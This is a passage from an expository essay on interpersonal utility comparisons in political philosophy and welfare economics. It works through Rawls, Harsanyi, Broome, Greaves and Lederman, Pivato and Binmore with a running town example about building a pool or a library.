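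If people did share one, he says, they would all want whatever tastes and character traits scored highest in their circumstances. Suppose the town has built the pool, and everyone, including Ben, ranks being Ana with the pool above being Ben with the pool. Ben would then have a reason to exchange his love of books for a love of swimming if he could. Rawls calls people like this "bare persons", because they are ready to give up any conviction or attachment for a life with greater overall satisfaction. Arrow had similar misgivings about his own formula. He wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities denies "his individuality in a deep sense".

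This objection is strong if the shared ranking describes what each citizen wants for himself, but weaker if it only records judgements about who is better off. Ben can agree that swimmers do better than readers in this town without wanting to become a swimmer, just as a mother can admit she would worry less if she cared less about her children, without wanting to care less. An observer can compare Ana's gains with Ben's without telling either of them to change. Rawls's example of the two groups is harder for the observer to answer, because it gives a reason to expect observers from different groups to settle on different values of r.

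### The rate of exchange between goods

Primary goods still involve comparisons between people, and Rawls presents them as a basis for making those comparisons. They replace the question of how much Ben's gain counts against Ana's with the question of how much one good counts against another, which somebody has to answer once the index includes more than one good.

Suppose factory workers earn $30,000 a year and have 2 points of workplace authority, while clerks earn $24,000 and have 6. If a point of authority is worth $1,000, the factory workers' index, in thousands of dollars, is 32 and the clerks' is 30, so the clerks are worse off. If a point is worth $2,000, the factory workers have 34 and the clerks have 36, so the factory workers are worse off. The groups change places at $1,500. Since the difference principle gives the worst-off group absolute priority, a small change in the value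 of authority can shift that priority from one group to the other.

Rawls leaves the general problem of the index unsolved. He acknowledges that the choice between private-property democracy and democratic socialism depends on the weights for authority, income and self-respect. He answers that the parties need to fix only the general form of the index and some constraints, such as the priority of basic liberties. They can leave the details to later stages, when more is known about the society. The citizens' two capacities are supposed to guide the weights throughout. These capacities give a plausible reason for ranking freedom of conscience above money, but they don't determine whether a point of authority is worth $1,000 or $2,000.

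The weight on authority still differs from r because it is the same for everyone, citizens can debate it in public, and nobody needs to know how much Ben enjoys being in charge. Rawls says his difficulties in comparing people are moral and practical, whereas utilitarians face the problem of knowing other minds.

An index of income alone avoids the weights, but in 1979 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that a difference principle based on it can conflict with unanimous preferences. For example, everyone might prefer shorter hours and lower pay to longer hours and higher pay. Because the index ignores leisure, the principle would still favour the system with higher pay for the lowest group. Rawls didn't think this a serious problem, since respect for unanimity has only a subordinate place in his theory, whereas it is one of the three premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

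### People who need more

Arrow objected in 1973 that people with equal incomes may have very different medical needs and tastes. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's case illustrates this for disability. Ben has a disability and gets half as much welfare as Ana from any sum of money. Three rules for dividing $100 between them give very different results.

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | $80 | $20 |
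| Maximin applied to money | $50 | $50 |
| Maximin applied to welfare | $20 | $80 |

If Ana and Ben have $50 each, they are equally well off on an index of income. Giving Ben $80 would make their welfare equal at about 8.9, but calculating that requires knowing how much welfare each gets from money. Sen proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. An index of capabilities would show that Ben can do less with the same $50, without measuring how satisfied he is.

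Rawls treats tastes and medical needs separately. On tastes, he imagines one person content with milk, bread and beans, and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argues that citizens can form and revise their own aims. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to give them less because others did not adjust theirs. The strength of a desire does not by itself give anyone a claim on society's resources. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people oppose others' beliefs.

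This reply assumes that people can revise their aims, yet Rawls objected that bare persons would give up anything. He can distinguish the two cases, because his citizens adjust their plans to fit a fair share of resources, while bare persons change their aims to get more satisfaction. But someone with an expensive lifelong commitment may not find it much easier to give up for fairness than for satisfaction.

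Rawls doesn't extend this reply to illness or disability. He sets special medical needs aside and assumes everyone's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range. Legislators might later decide how much to spend on normal health needs, and he hopes to extend that solution to harder cases. If this approach fails even for normal needs, he says, the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned. He also suggests that Sen's capabilities may be an essential complement to primary goods. The equal split in the table therefore comes from the simplest index and is not his considered answer about Ben.

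### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's answer

Harsanyi attacked maximin both as a rule for individual choice and as a principle of justice. He argued that, as a rule for choice, it would make someone take a tedious job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. He added that a person who follows maximin still implicitly assigns probabilities, because she acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so.

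Under maximin, the chooser prefers plan S, worth 0.45 to each neighbour, to both P and R. With a fixed probability of being Ben, she could rank S above P only if that probability was more than 0.55, and above R only if it was less than 0.45. No probability meets both conditions, so she can't simply be overestimating her chance of being Ben or of being Ana. She acts as if she were bound to be whoever does worst under the plan she picks. Harsanyi considers this irrational in any case.

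Harsanyi's best-known example against maximin as a principle of justice involves two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. If treated, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few more months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, but that it is common sense to treat the patient the drug would help most.

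The example is less decisive than it looks, because whichever patient goes without the drug dies now. If the patients are the same age and their lives have gone equally well so far, the worst result is the same either way. Harsanyi notes that Rawls breaks such ties by comparing how the next-worst-off person fares, which favours giving the drug to the patient who would recover.

Another of his examples avoids this problem. A society can spend surplus money on teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted student who badly wants to learn it, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain very little. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training, however large the student's gain would be. No finite welfare weight has this effect, since a large enough gain to the student would outweigh the other person's weighted gain.

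The example counts against giving the worst off absolute priority, but it doesn't show that we should add utilities without giving them any priority. An observer who adds square roots gives extra weight to people with less and would still pay for the mathematics if the student gained enough. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff, because the argument for maximin isn't compelling and adding utilities is only one of many possible rules.

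Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a country also has to decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of basic moral principles.

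Rawls's 1982 essay suggests a better answer, which doesn't depend on numbers. Rawls says that different relationships make different facts relevant. Doctors look at medical need, teachers may consider effort, and people buying birthday presents think about what will please. Primary goods are for judging the basic structure within which citizens cooperate over a whole life. This answers Harsanyi's question about the boundary, but only partly answers his national examples. A country's health service and schools affect people's prospects from birth, so they seem to be part of the basic structure. Rawls avoids the medical example by leaving special health needs out of the theory, so a country can't use the difference principle to decide whom to treat either.

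Harsanyi thought the two theories usually agree in practice. He recommended maximin as an approximation in the study of taxation, because it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities. In a later essay he warned that absolute priority for the worst off could lead to extreme redistribution and possibly civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often applied maximin to income tax without getting extreme results. If taxes are so high that people earn less, there is less money for the poorest, so even a government that cares only about them has a reason to limit taxes on the rich.

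## When choosers disagree about the weights

Rawls expected people with different ways of life to rank lives differently. Suppose two observers follow Harsanyi's procedure for Ana and Ben. Observer A settles on r = 2 and observer B settles on r = 0.5. Observer A's sums are 1 for P, 1.8 for Q and 2 for R, so she would build the library. Observer B's sums are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, so she would build the pool.

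Both observers meet the procedure's standard of impartiality, which does not fix the value of r. Observer B may suspect that A is biased towards Ben, but her only evidence is that A's value of r seems too high, which is what they disagree about.

Without uniformity, Harsanyi's result reduces to what Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Each observer still averages everyone's utilities, but uses her own utility function for each person. Observer A's function for Ben runs from 0 to 2, and observer B's runs from 0 to 0.5. If all 1,000 residents of the town took a turn as observer, they could produce 1,000 different formulas, each giving every resident a weight of 1/1,000.

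### Putting the causes of taste into the description

Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would not disagree in this way. In 1955 he wrote that when two people want different things, we can look for the psychological differences responsible and judge how they affect each person's satisfaction. In 1977 he proposed a single function that takes a situation and the causes that shaped a person's preferences, and gives the utility that person would get. He argued that this function must be the same for every observer because the laws of psychology determine it. He attributed any remaining disagreement to ignorance of those laws.

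In 1972, Kolm made the argument more general by adding whatever makes people's preferences differ to the description of what they are ranking. Say Ana wants a pool because she grew up by a lake, and Ben wants a library because he grew up among books. They can instead rank "a pool, for someone who grew up by a lake" and "a library, for someone who grew up among books". Kolm thought that once the descriptions include every cause of their tastes, nothing is left to make them disagree. They would then share one ranking, which he called a fundamental preference.

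Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that a cause still shapes people's preferences after we add it to the description of their options. When Ana considers a childhood among books, she still does so as someone who grew up by a lake. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with an adviser's tastes, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he would care less about knowledge as an adviser, but he prefers the academic's life because he cares about knowledge now.

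Broome accepts that psychology might give us one function for everybody, but he points out that such a function contains many preference rankings, one for each set of causes. The made-up numbers below show what goes wrong if we try to turn these rankings into a single one.

| | Ana's life with the pool | Ben's life with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with Ana's background | 10 | 12 |
| Someone with Ben's background | 5 | 8 |

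Each row represents one person's preferences, and both people would rather have Ben's life. To get a single ranking, we might score each life by the preferences of the person who leads it. Ana's life then gets 10 and Ben's gets 8, so Ana's ranks higher although neither person prefers it. But we could double the numbers in the second row without changing the preferences they represent. Ben's life would then get 16 and rank higher.

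### Predicting satisfaction and preferring a life

A defender of Harsanyi could object that the numbers are amounts of satisfaction, so we aren't free to double a row. Mongin thinks Harsanyi had something like this in mind. On this reading, any informed observer can work out that Ana gets 10 from her life and Ben gets 8 from his.

Mongin replies that predicting how satisfied someone will be is different from preferring to be that person. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker so that each would rather be the other. They may both understand the two lives perfectly and agree on how satisfying each one is, but the shoemaker still wants the money and the banker the peace of mind.

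We could require observers to rank lives by predicted satisfaction, whatever the observers themselves prefer. Observers A and B would then agree on r once they agreed on the psychology. But the town would then no longer need observers, so Mongin advises people who believe in such objective comparisons to approach ethics more directly. They would also have to explain why the standard should be satisfaction rather than, for instance, what people learn or achieve.

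Harsanyi and Arrow also suggest an argument for uniformity that doesn't depend on causes. If Ana took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. Living as Ben would therefore be exactly as good for her, or for anyone else who became him, as it is for Ben. If people prefer what is better for them, they should all have the same preference between becoming Ben and becoming Ana.

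Broome accepts all of this except the claim that people prefer what is better for them. Whether Ben is better off than Ana can hardly depend on what Broome happens to want, so it is hard to defend the claim by holding that a life is better for a person because the person prefers it. If the claim is instead that rational and well-informed people prefer whatever is in fact better, then when observers A and B disagree, at least one of them must be irrational or misinformed. Broome finds this implausible, because he thinks there are several kinds of good in life and no objective scale for trading all of them against each other. Someone who believes that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good could still accept the argument.

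### Hammond's partial defence

Hammond separates the claim in Kolm's argument that people can have preferences about the causes of preferences from the claim that everyone would then have the same preferences.

To support the claim that a cause can also be an object of preference, Hammond introduces "ethical types". A person's type determines their utility function and is also part of what other people consider when they imagine becoming that person. The types are hard to define because each one has to include preferences about being every other type. Mathematicians later solved a similar problem that Harsanyi faced in game theory, where a player's type includes beliefs about the other players' types. Hammond leaves the problem for ethical types unsolved, though he thinks a limited list of characteristics may be enough for now.

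Broome had not denied this part of Kolm's argument. He says that something can be both a cause and an object of preference, just as one person can be both an alderman and an almoner, but the two roles are still different. Hammond says plainly that he has not shown that everyone would have the same preferences. Observers A and B could describe every life by its ethical type and still disagree about r.

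### Averages and majorities

Averaging the two observers' weights gives a result that depends on whose unit we measure in. The weight r is the value of Ben's unit in terms of Ana's, and the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. We could just as well state the value of Ana's unit in terms of Ben's. Observer A then says 0.5 and observer B says 2, so the mean is again 1.25, but now one of Ana's units counts for 1.25 of Ben's, and r is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Q has the largest sum at both values of r, but it wouldn't if A and B disagreed by enough.

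| Observers' values of r | r if we average in Ana's units | Largest sum | r if we average in Ben's units | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | Q | 0.8 | Q |
| 4 and 0.25 | 2.13 | R | 0.47 | P |

If the two observers give values of 4 and 0.25 for r, the town builds the library if it averages them in Ana's units and the pool if it averages them in Ben's. It could stop the choice of units from affecting the result by multiplying the two values and taking the square root, which gives r = 1 in either unit. It would still have to decide whether both observers should have the same influence.

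Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, note that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies to observers too, so a combined ranking that meets its premises must follow a weighted sum of the observers' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine these weights, just as it didn't determine the weights on Ana and Ben. Depending on how much weight the town gives each observer, the combined r can be anything between 0.5 and 2, so any of the three plans can win.

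Observers can take a majority vote between plans instead of averaging their values of r. When an observer compares plans by their sums and only two people are affected, her preference between two plans flips at a single value of r, such as 2/3 for P and Q. With an odd number of observers, the majority therefore always agrees with the observer whose r is in the middle. The result is the same in Ana's units or Ben's, and an observer can't pull it towards her own view by naming an extreme value.

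This no longer works when the plans affect a third neighbour, Cara. Suppose there are three new plans and three observers, each of whom counts a different neighbour's utility double.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum if Ana counts double | Sum if Ben counts double | Sum if Cara counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

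Two of the three observers prefer X to Z, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer Y to X. Whichever plan the town picks, a majority would rather have a different one.

### Why most rules give everyone a veto

The town could avoid cycles by using Adler's Pooling Rule, which accepts only unanimous comparisons. But observers A and B rank P, Q and R in opposite orders, so this rule leaves all three unranked. Greaves and Lederman call a rule "spineless" if it never ranks one option above another when even one observer strictly prefers the second. Such a rule could not rank much unless many people shared very similar values.

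They prove that the unanimity rule is far from the only spineless one. Their theorem is about rankings of lives, such as being Ben under R, and it applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

1. If every observer strictly prefers one life to another, the rule ranks it as better.
2. If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
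3. How the rule ranks two lives depends only on how the observers rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. For some set of lives, the rule can handle any combination of rankings the observers might have of any four of them.
5. The rule gives no observer a special role because of who they are. It may give Ana extra say about her own life, provided it gives Ben the same extra say about his.

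A further, trivial condition is that every life is at least as good as itself. Any rule that meets all the conditions is spineless for the set of lives in condition 4.

The proof builds on Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. The first four conditions imply that if a group of observers can get its way on one pair of lives even when everybody else disagrees, it can do so on every pair. They also imply that there is exactly one group that always gets its way when its members agree and whose members each have a veto. Under the fifth condition, the rule can't favour some observers over others, so this group must include everyone.

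Arrow also required the rule to rank every pair of options, and he concluded that only a dictatorship could meet his conditions. Greaves and Lederman drop that requirement because some lives may be impossible to compare. Dropping it avoids a dictatorship but gives everyone a veto. Asking observers about lotteries doesn't help either, because each observer's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Sen showed in 1970 that the extra information allows no new rules as long as condition 3 holds.

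Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up condition 3, since they know of no good argument for it in this setting. One rule that gives it up is the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that the observers disagree with least. Suppose 100 observers are judging plans X, Y and Z, and 40 of them count Ana double, 35 count Ben double and 25 count Cara double. For each possible ranking, we count the observers who would reverse each of the three pairs of plans, then add the three counts. The ranking X, Z, Y has the lowest total, 25 + 35 + 60 = 120, so the town chooses X.

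But 60 of the 100 observers prefer Y to X. If the town learned that Z couldn't be built, it would switch from X to Y, even though nobody had changed their mind about either plan. Ana might reasonably ask why her plan should depend on whether the town could have built something else.

Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a rule like Kemeny–Young that uses utilities, but they don't offer one. They don't propose the Kemeny–Young rule itself because it ignores observers' views about lotteries and so can't measure how large anyone's gain is. They also consider the Borda rule, which gives each life points for its position in each observer's ranking and adds up the points. They think anyone who believes positions matter that much could compare the positions of outcomes in Ana's and Ben's own rankings, without consulting observers.

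A common argument for condition 3 in elections is that without it voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Greaves and Lederman set this argument aside because they are asking what makes one life better than another, which isn't decided by vote. But a town that asks its residents to act as observers has to rely on what they report, so the argument applies there.

### Ranking plans with a range of weights

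The town may not have to settle on a single value of r. In 1970 Sen proposed a version of utilitarianism in which we know only that the weights lie within some range. One option is better than another if its weighted sum is larger for every weight in the range. Sen expected people to agree, without exact weights, that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could not have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

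For the three original plans, the result depends on how wide the range is.

| Range of r | What the town can conclude | Plans still in contention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | Nothing | P, Q, R |
| 0.8 to 2 | Q is better than P | Q, R |
| 0.8 to 1.4 | Q is better than P and R | Q |

Even the widest of these ranges settles some choices. Plan T, the pool a donor would help pay for, has a larger sum than R whenever r is below 100. Ben prefers R, so the neighbours aren't unanimous. But observers A and B both prefer T, and so does anyone whose r lies between theirs.

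The widest range also rules out settling the dispute between A and B by tossing a coin between their favourite plans. The toss gives each neighbour an expected utility of 0.5, while Q gives each 0.6, so Ana, Ben and both observers would prefer Q.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that people can make rough comparisons of this kind. Almost everyone would agree that a healthy, comfortable person with healthy friends is better off than a prisoner in a concentration camp. People also compare different versions of themselves when they decide whether to get an education or go into therapy, which may change what they want. If they can compare their present and future selves, Pivato thinks, they can probably compare themselves with at least some other people. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato 2011) applies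 the idea to gains and losses, which are what r measures.

In one of his models, the range depends on how psychologically different two people are. Everyone's utility scale has the same zero, but the units may differ by a factor of up to c^d, where d is the psychological distance between the two people and c is a constant greater than 1. Suppose c is 2 and our best guess for r is 1. If the distance between Ana and Ben is 1, r lies between 0.5 and 2, and the town can't rank its three original plans. If the distance is 0.5, r lies between 0.71 and 1.41, so Q is best. The model takes the distances as given, so the town would still have to find a way to measure how different Ana and Ben are.

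Pivato also considers appointing a jury and accepting only the comparisons on which all the jurors agree. This is the unanimity rule again, and it works well only if the jurors' values of r are fairly close. If one juror thinks r is 1,000, the town can no longer conclude that T is better than R. It could require only a two-thirds majority, but Pivato points out that the rankings could then be circular. It could also leave her off the jury, but then whoever chooses the jurors would partly decide how much Ana and Ben count.

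How the town should handle a wide range depends on why it is wide. The ratio r may have a true value that nobody knows, or it may have no exact value. Pivato compares this to asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics there is always an answer, even if our clocks aren't good enough to find it. In relativity, some events are so far apart in space and so close in time that neither happened before the other. If r has a true value, the town can narrow the range by learning more about what the pool and the library would do for Ana and Ben. If it doesn't, learning more will help only up to a point, and the town will need another way to choose among the remaining plans.

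## Taking the weights from a society's existing norms

If a town can't settle on a value of r by learning more about Ana and Ben, it could ask what its residents already treat as fair. Binmore (2007) builds a theory of welfare weights on this idea in *The Origins of Fair Play*. He thinks people use a rough version of the original position every day, and that their culture has taught them the weights they need for it.

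### Fairness as a way of choosing among stable arrangements

Suppose the town offers Ana and Ben $120 a month for swimming lessons and books, but pays only in months when they agree how to divide it. They could settle on $60 each, or $100 for Ana and $20 for Ben. Either custom could last for years, because whoever demands more than their usual share can expect the other to refuse, and then neither gets anything.

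Game theorists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If people deal with each other indefinitely, care enough about the future and can see what the others do, any arrangement they all prefer to a breakdown of cooperation can be an equilibrium. This result dates from the 1950s and is known as the folk theorem. A society therefore has many possible stable arrangements and has to coordinate on one, just as drivers have to coordinate on one side of the road.

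Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved as a way for people to make this choice. His examples are small, such as who goes through a door first or how much of a popular dish each person takes. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains that he expects imitation and competition between groups to eliminate wasteful conventions, so people mainly need fairness norms to choose among arrangements that are both stable and efficient.

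He thinks all these norms share a structure, which the original position describes in a stylized way. People judge as if they had bargained behind the veil, but without deliberating, much as they speak grammatically without having studied grammar.

In Binmore's account of how this began, our ancestors shared food as insurance against hunger. Vampire bats, which are likely to die after about sixty hours without feeding, do something similar. A bat that has found blood will often regurgitate some for a roostmate that has helped it before. A forager who agrees to share before the day's search doesn't know whether she will be lucky or unlucky, so she has to consider both positions. He suggests that people came to imagine being someone else in the way they already imagined their own possible futures.

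Families provided a model for the weights. Under William Hamilton's rule in biology, we should expect animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related, so a full cousin counts for one eighth as much as oneself. People could then have extended the practice to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives, with society deciding how closely related they were supposed to be.

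### Empathetic preferences and social indices

Binmore uses the term "empathetic preferences" for the extended preferences that people use in fairness judgements. Ana expresses such a preference if she says she would rather be Ben with $80 for books than herself with $40 for lessons. Like Harsanyi, Binmore relies on the principle of acceptance, so once we match the zeros of Ana's and Ben's scales, r alone describes her empathetic preferences.

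Binmore expresses r by giving each person a social index and dividing their utility by it. If Ana's index is 2 and Ben's is 1, two units of her utility count as much as one of his, so r is 2. A person's welfare weight is therefore 1 divided by their index.

So far this describes one person's rate of exchange, and someone else's might differ, which is why Harsanyi needed the uniformity assumption. In a chapter of the volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, Binmore objects that Harsanyi's veil is so thick that people forget their empathetic preferences and must somehow form new ones. Binmore's own thin veil hides who people are but leaves them the empathetic preferences they have learned from their culture.

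People learn these indices by unconsciously copying others they admire or respect, so people with similar backgrounds tend to use similar indices. But the indices can differ between societies, and between settings within one society. For example, Ana's index at a dinner party may differ from her index at work.

### With and without an enforcer

Suppose Ana would get a utility of 4 from the whole monthly fund, Ben would get a utility of 2 from it, and each person's utility is proportional to their share. Their utilities, a and b, then satisfy a/4 + b/2 = 1 whenever they divide the whole fund. Without an agreement, both have a utility of zero, which we treat as the same level of welfare for each of them.

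Ana and Ben now bargain as if a coin toss would decide which of them will be Ana and which will be Ben. Both indices start at 1, so their units count equally. If they give Ana $40 and Ben $80, each bargainer gets 4/3 whichever way the coin falls. If they give Ana all $120, each has an even chance of 4 or 0, which averages 2. If someone will enforce the agreement, both prefer to give everything to Ana.

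The same reasoning works for other indices, say w for Ana and v for Ben. With even odds, each bargainer values an arrangement at (a/w + b/v)/2. Because they share the same indices, they agree that the arrangement with the largest weighted sum is best. This is Harsanyi's rule, with weights taken from the bargainers' culture.

This agreement does not hold without an enforcer. Whoever turns out to be Ben gets nothing and has no reason to respect an imaginary coin toss, so he can ask for another one. Binmore takes Rawls's worry about the strains of commitment to its extreme and allows only agreements that never give anybody a reason to ask for another toss. Each bargainer must then do equally well whichever way the coin falls. Since the two are in the same position behind the veil, they also do as well as each other, so a/w = b/v. They agree on the largest utilities that satisfy this equation.

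| Ana's index | Ben's index | Utilities with an enforcer (Ana, Ben) | Utilities without one (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4, 0 | 1.33, 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | every division ties | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2.4, 0.8 |

A higher index gives Ana more when the agreement must be self-policing, but gives her utility less weight when the two of them maximize a weighted sum. Binmore calls the self-policing split egalitarian because it equalizes their gains after each gain is divided by that person's index. This split also maximizes the smaller of the two adjusted gains, as maximin would, but it can still be very unequal in dollars or in utility.

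Which rule suits a real society depends on who enforces it. Binmore accepts that the government should maximize a weighted sum if we think of it as a powerful and benign outsider that carries out what citizens have agreed. But officials have their own interests, so a fuller account has to include them among the people whose behaviour the agreement must constrain. No outsider is then left to enforce it, and his argument leads to the egalitarian split.

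### The empathy equilibrium

Binmore uses the Nash bargaining solution to explain why a society has one set of indices rather than another. This solution selects the agreement that maximizes the product of two people's gains over having no agreement. Binmore treats it as a prediction of what two rational people would agree to if they bargained face to face and used whatever power they had.

If Ana and Ben bargained without a veil, a split of $40 for Ana and $80 for Ben would give a product of their utilities of 4/3 × 4/3, or 1.78. The solution is $60 each, which gives Ana a utility of 2 and Ben a utility of 1, for the highest possible product, 2. We don't need r to find this split, because if we doubled all of Ben's utilities, every product would double and the same split would still have the highest one.

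Binmore then proposes a test for empathetic preferences. Each bargainer asks whether she would gain, behind the veil, by convincing everyone that her empathetic preferences were different. She judges the result by the preferences she actually has. If neither bargainer would gain, their preferences form an empathy equilibrium.

We can apply the test to Ana and Ben when nobody enforces their agreement:

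1. Both bargainers start by counting Ana's and Ben's units equally. Bargaining honestly, each gets 1.33 in either role.
2. One of them now pretends to believe that Ana's unit is worth only 0.75 of Ben's. To stop her from asking for another toss, the agreement has to give her more utility if she turns out to be Ana.
3. The Nash solution for the bargain behind the veil now gives her 2 as Ana and 1.5 as Ben. By the standard she professes, both are worth 1.5. The other bargainer gets 1 in either role.
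4. By her real standard, she has an even chance of 2 or 1.5. This is worth 1.75 to her, so the pretence pays, and equal indices are not an empathy equilibrium.

If both bargainers really count Ana's unit as half of Ben's, pretending no longer helps.

| Real value of Ana's unit (Ben's = 1) | Value she professes | Her utility as Ana | Her utility as Ben | Average by her real standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
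| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This can affect a real society even if nobody lies. Someone who happens to have unusual empathetic preferences, like those in the second row, will do better than her neighbours. People who see this will copy her, and preferences will stop changing only when no variant does better than the usual ones.

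In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore reports a general result he proved in an earlier book. When everyone shares the same empathetic preferences and these form an empathy equilibrium, bargaining behind the veil gives people exactly what they would have got by bargaining face to face. This is true with or without an enforcer. He concludes that, given enough time, social evolution will "leach out all moral content" from the original position.

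Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, makes the same claim about the egalitarian split and explains how to find the indices. We draw a line from the outcome without an agreement to the Nash outcome, and its slope is the ratio between the indices. For Ana and Ben, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so Ana's index is twice Ben's and r is 2.

With these indices, the weighted sum a/2 + b is 2 however they divide the fund, so it doesn't single out the Nash outcome. The tie disappears if each extra dollar is worth less than the last. For instance, if a²/8 + b²/2 = 1, the Nash solution still gives them 2 and 1, and that outcome also maximizes the weighted sum. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who used these indices would then recommend the same division.

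### How bargaining power enters the weights

Binmore distinguishes three time scales. In the short run, everyone's preferences stay the same. In the medium run, empathetic preferences change while people's preferences about their own lives do not. In the long run, those personal preferences change too. He believes that fairness norms operate in the short run, when circumstances have changed but the indices have not yet adjusted.

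Suppose a bookshop begins giving Ben two books for the price of one, so the whole fund would now give him a utility of 4. Under the old indices, Ana should have twice as much utility as Ben, so she gets $80 and he gets $40. Their utilities rise to 2.67 and 1.33, and they share the benefit of the discount without a quarrel. If they had an enforcer and maximized the old weighted sum instead, Ben would get all $120.

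But if they bargained face to face, they would now divide the money equally and each have a utility of 2. Over the medium run, the indices drift until Ana's and Ben's units count equally, and Ana loses what she had gained from the discount.

Face-to-face bargaining gives each of them $60 both before and after the discount, and would still do so if Ben came to value books ten times as much. The Nash solution treats a real increase in how much a dollar benefits him the same way as a change in the unit of his scale. So once the indices have fully adjusted, the "fair" division no longer depends on how much the money benefits him.

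The division does depend on what each of them can do without an agreement. At the original prices, if a club offers Ana free lessons, worth 1 to her, in any month when she and Ben fail to agree, the Nash solution gives her $75 and Ben $45. Her index is still twice Ben's, but the norm divides only what they gain beyond their fallbacks, and hers is now better, so she can hold out for more. Ben gets less than before, although he needs the money just as much.

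Binmore accepts this consequence, writing that the standards people use to compare utilities "necessarily reflect the underlying power structure" of their society, and that fairness is a way to balance power, not a substitute for it. In his medium run, r is the value at which a fair split matches the outcome of a power struggle, and no longer an impartial person's comparison of Ana's and Ben's gains.

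### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Seabright's *The evolution of fairness norms* (2006) argues that Binmore's story faces a dilemma. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves and their relatives, so fear of punishment has to keep them honest. If hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough for that, they could have bargained directly, and anyone with a moral sense would have done worse than rivals who pursued their own interests. If they couldn't, a moral sense might have helped them coordinate, but cheats would have undermined many of their agreements. For example, someone who found honey alone in the forest could eat some and hide the rest.

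Seabright adds that Binmore has no model of how a gene for the deep structure of fairness would have spread. Seabright's own solution is that some people repay kindness and punish cheating even when they gain nothing by it. A few such people can make it worthwhile for everybody else to seem trustworthy. Binmore (2006) replies to Seabright and another critic that we can predict behaviour rather well in most of the relevant experiments by assuming that people want to maximize their average winnings.

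The dispute affects the rule for dividing the fund, because Binmore derived the egalitarian split by assuming that whoever loses the imaginary coin toss will demand another. If people sometimes keep a bargain because they consider it fair, Ana and Ben could sustain some agreements that his argument rules out.

In comments published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that everyday norms involve an original position. Drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they expect others to do the same, and nobody has to compare the drivers' utilities. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations.

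The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who also contributed to the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, shows how a norm of equal division could evolve without a veil. Pairs of people each demand a share of a cake, get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole, and tend to copy whoever does well. If everyone demands half, no other demand can spread. But a population can also settle into a pattern where half the people demand two thirds and the others demand one third. Those who demand two thirds get it only when they meet someone who demands one third, which happens half the time, so they average one third of a cake, the same as everyone else.

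If fairness norms arose in these ways, they need not contain any value of r. We could still find indices that fit a custom of equal shares, but the people who follow the custom would not be using them.

Binmore replied that Rawls and Harsanyi had identified something real about human fairness, though he conceded that his method is speculative. His best evidence comes from psychology experiments in which people divided a surplus in proportion to each person's perceived worth, which has the same form as a/w = b/v. But as Binmore notes, what counted as worth depended heavily on the situation, and the psychologists have no rule for predicting it, so we can fit almost any division by choosing the indices afterwards. His theory would be more informative if it could predict the indices from people's bargaining positions, which he says is possible in principle, under ideal conditions.

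### Explaining a weight and justifying it

Even if the evolutionary story were true, it would only explain why residents consider $60 each a fair division. Ben could believe the explanation and still ask why he should accept less money once Ana has free lessons to fall back on.

Slavery is a more serious case. Seabright points out that slaves can't leave a social contract, which may help explain why many farming societies were so unequal. If fairness norms adjust to bargaining power, slaveholders and perhaps some slaves could come to regard very unequal shares as fair. We could then use the prevailing indices to predict what these people would call fair, but not as grounds for objecting to slavery.

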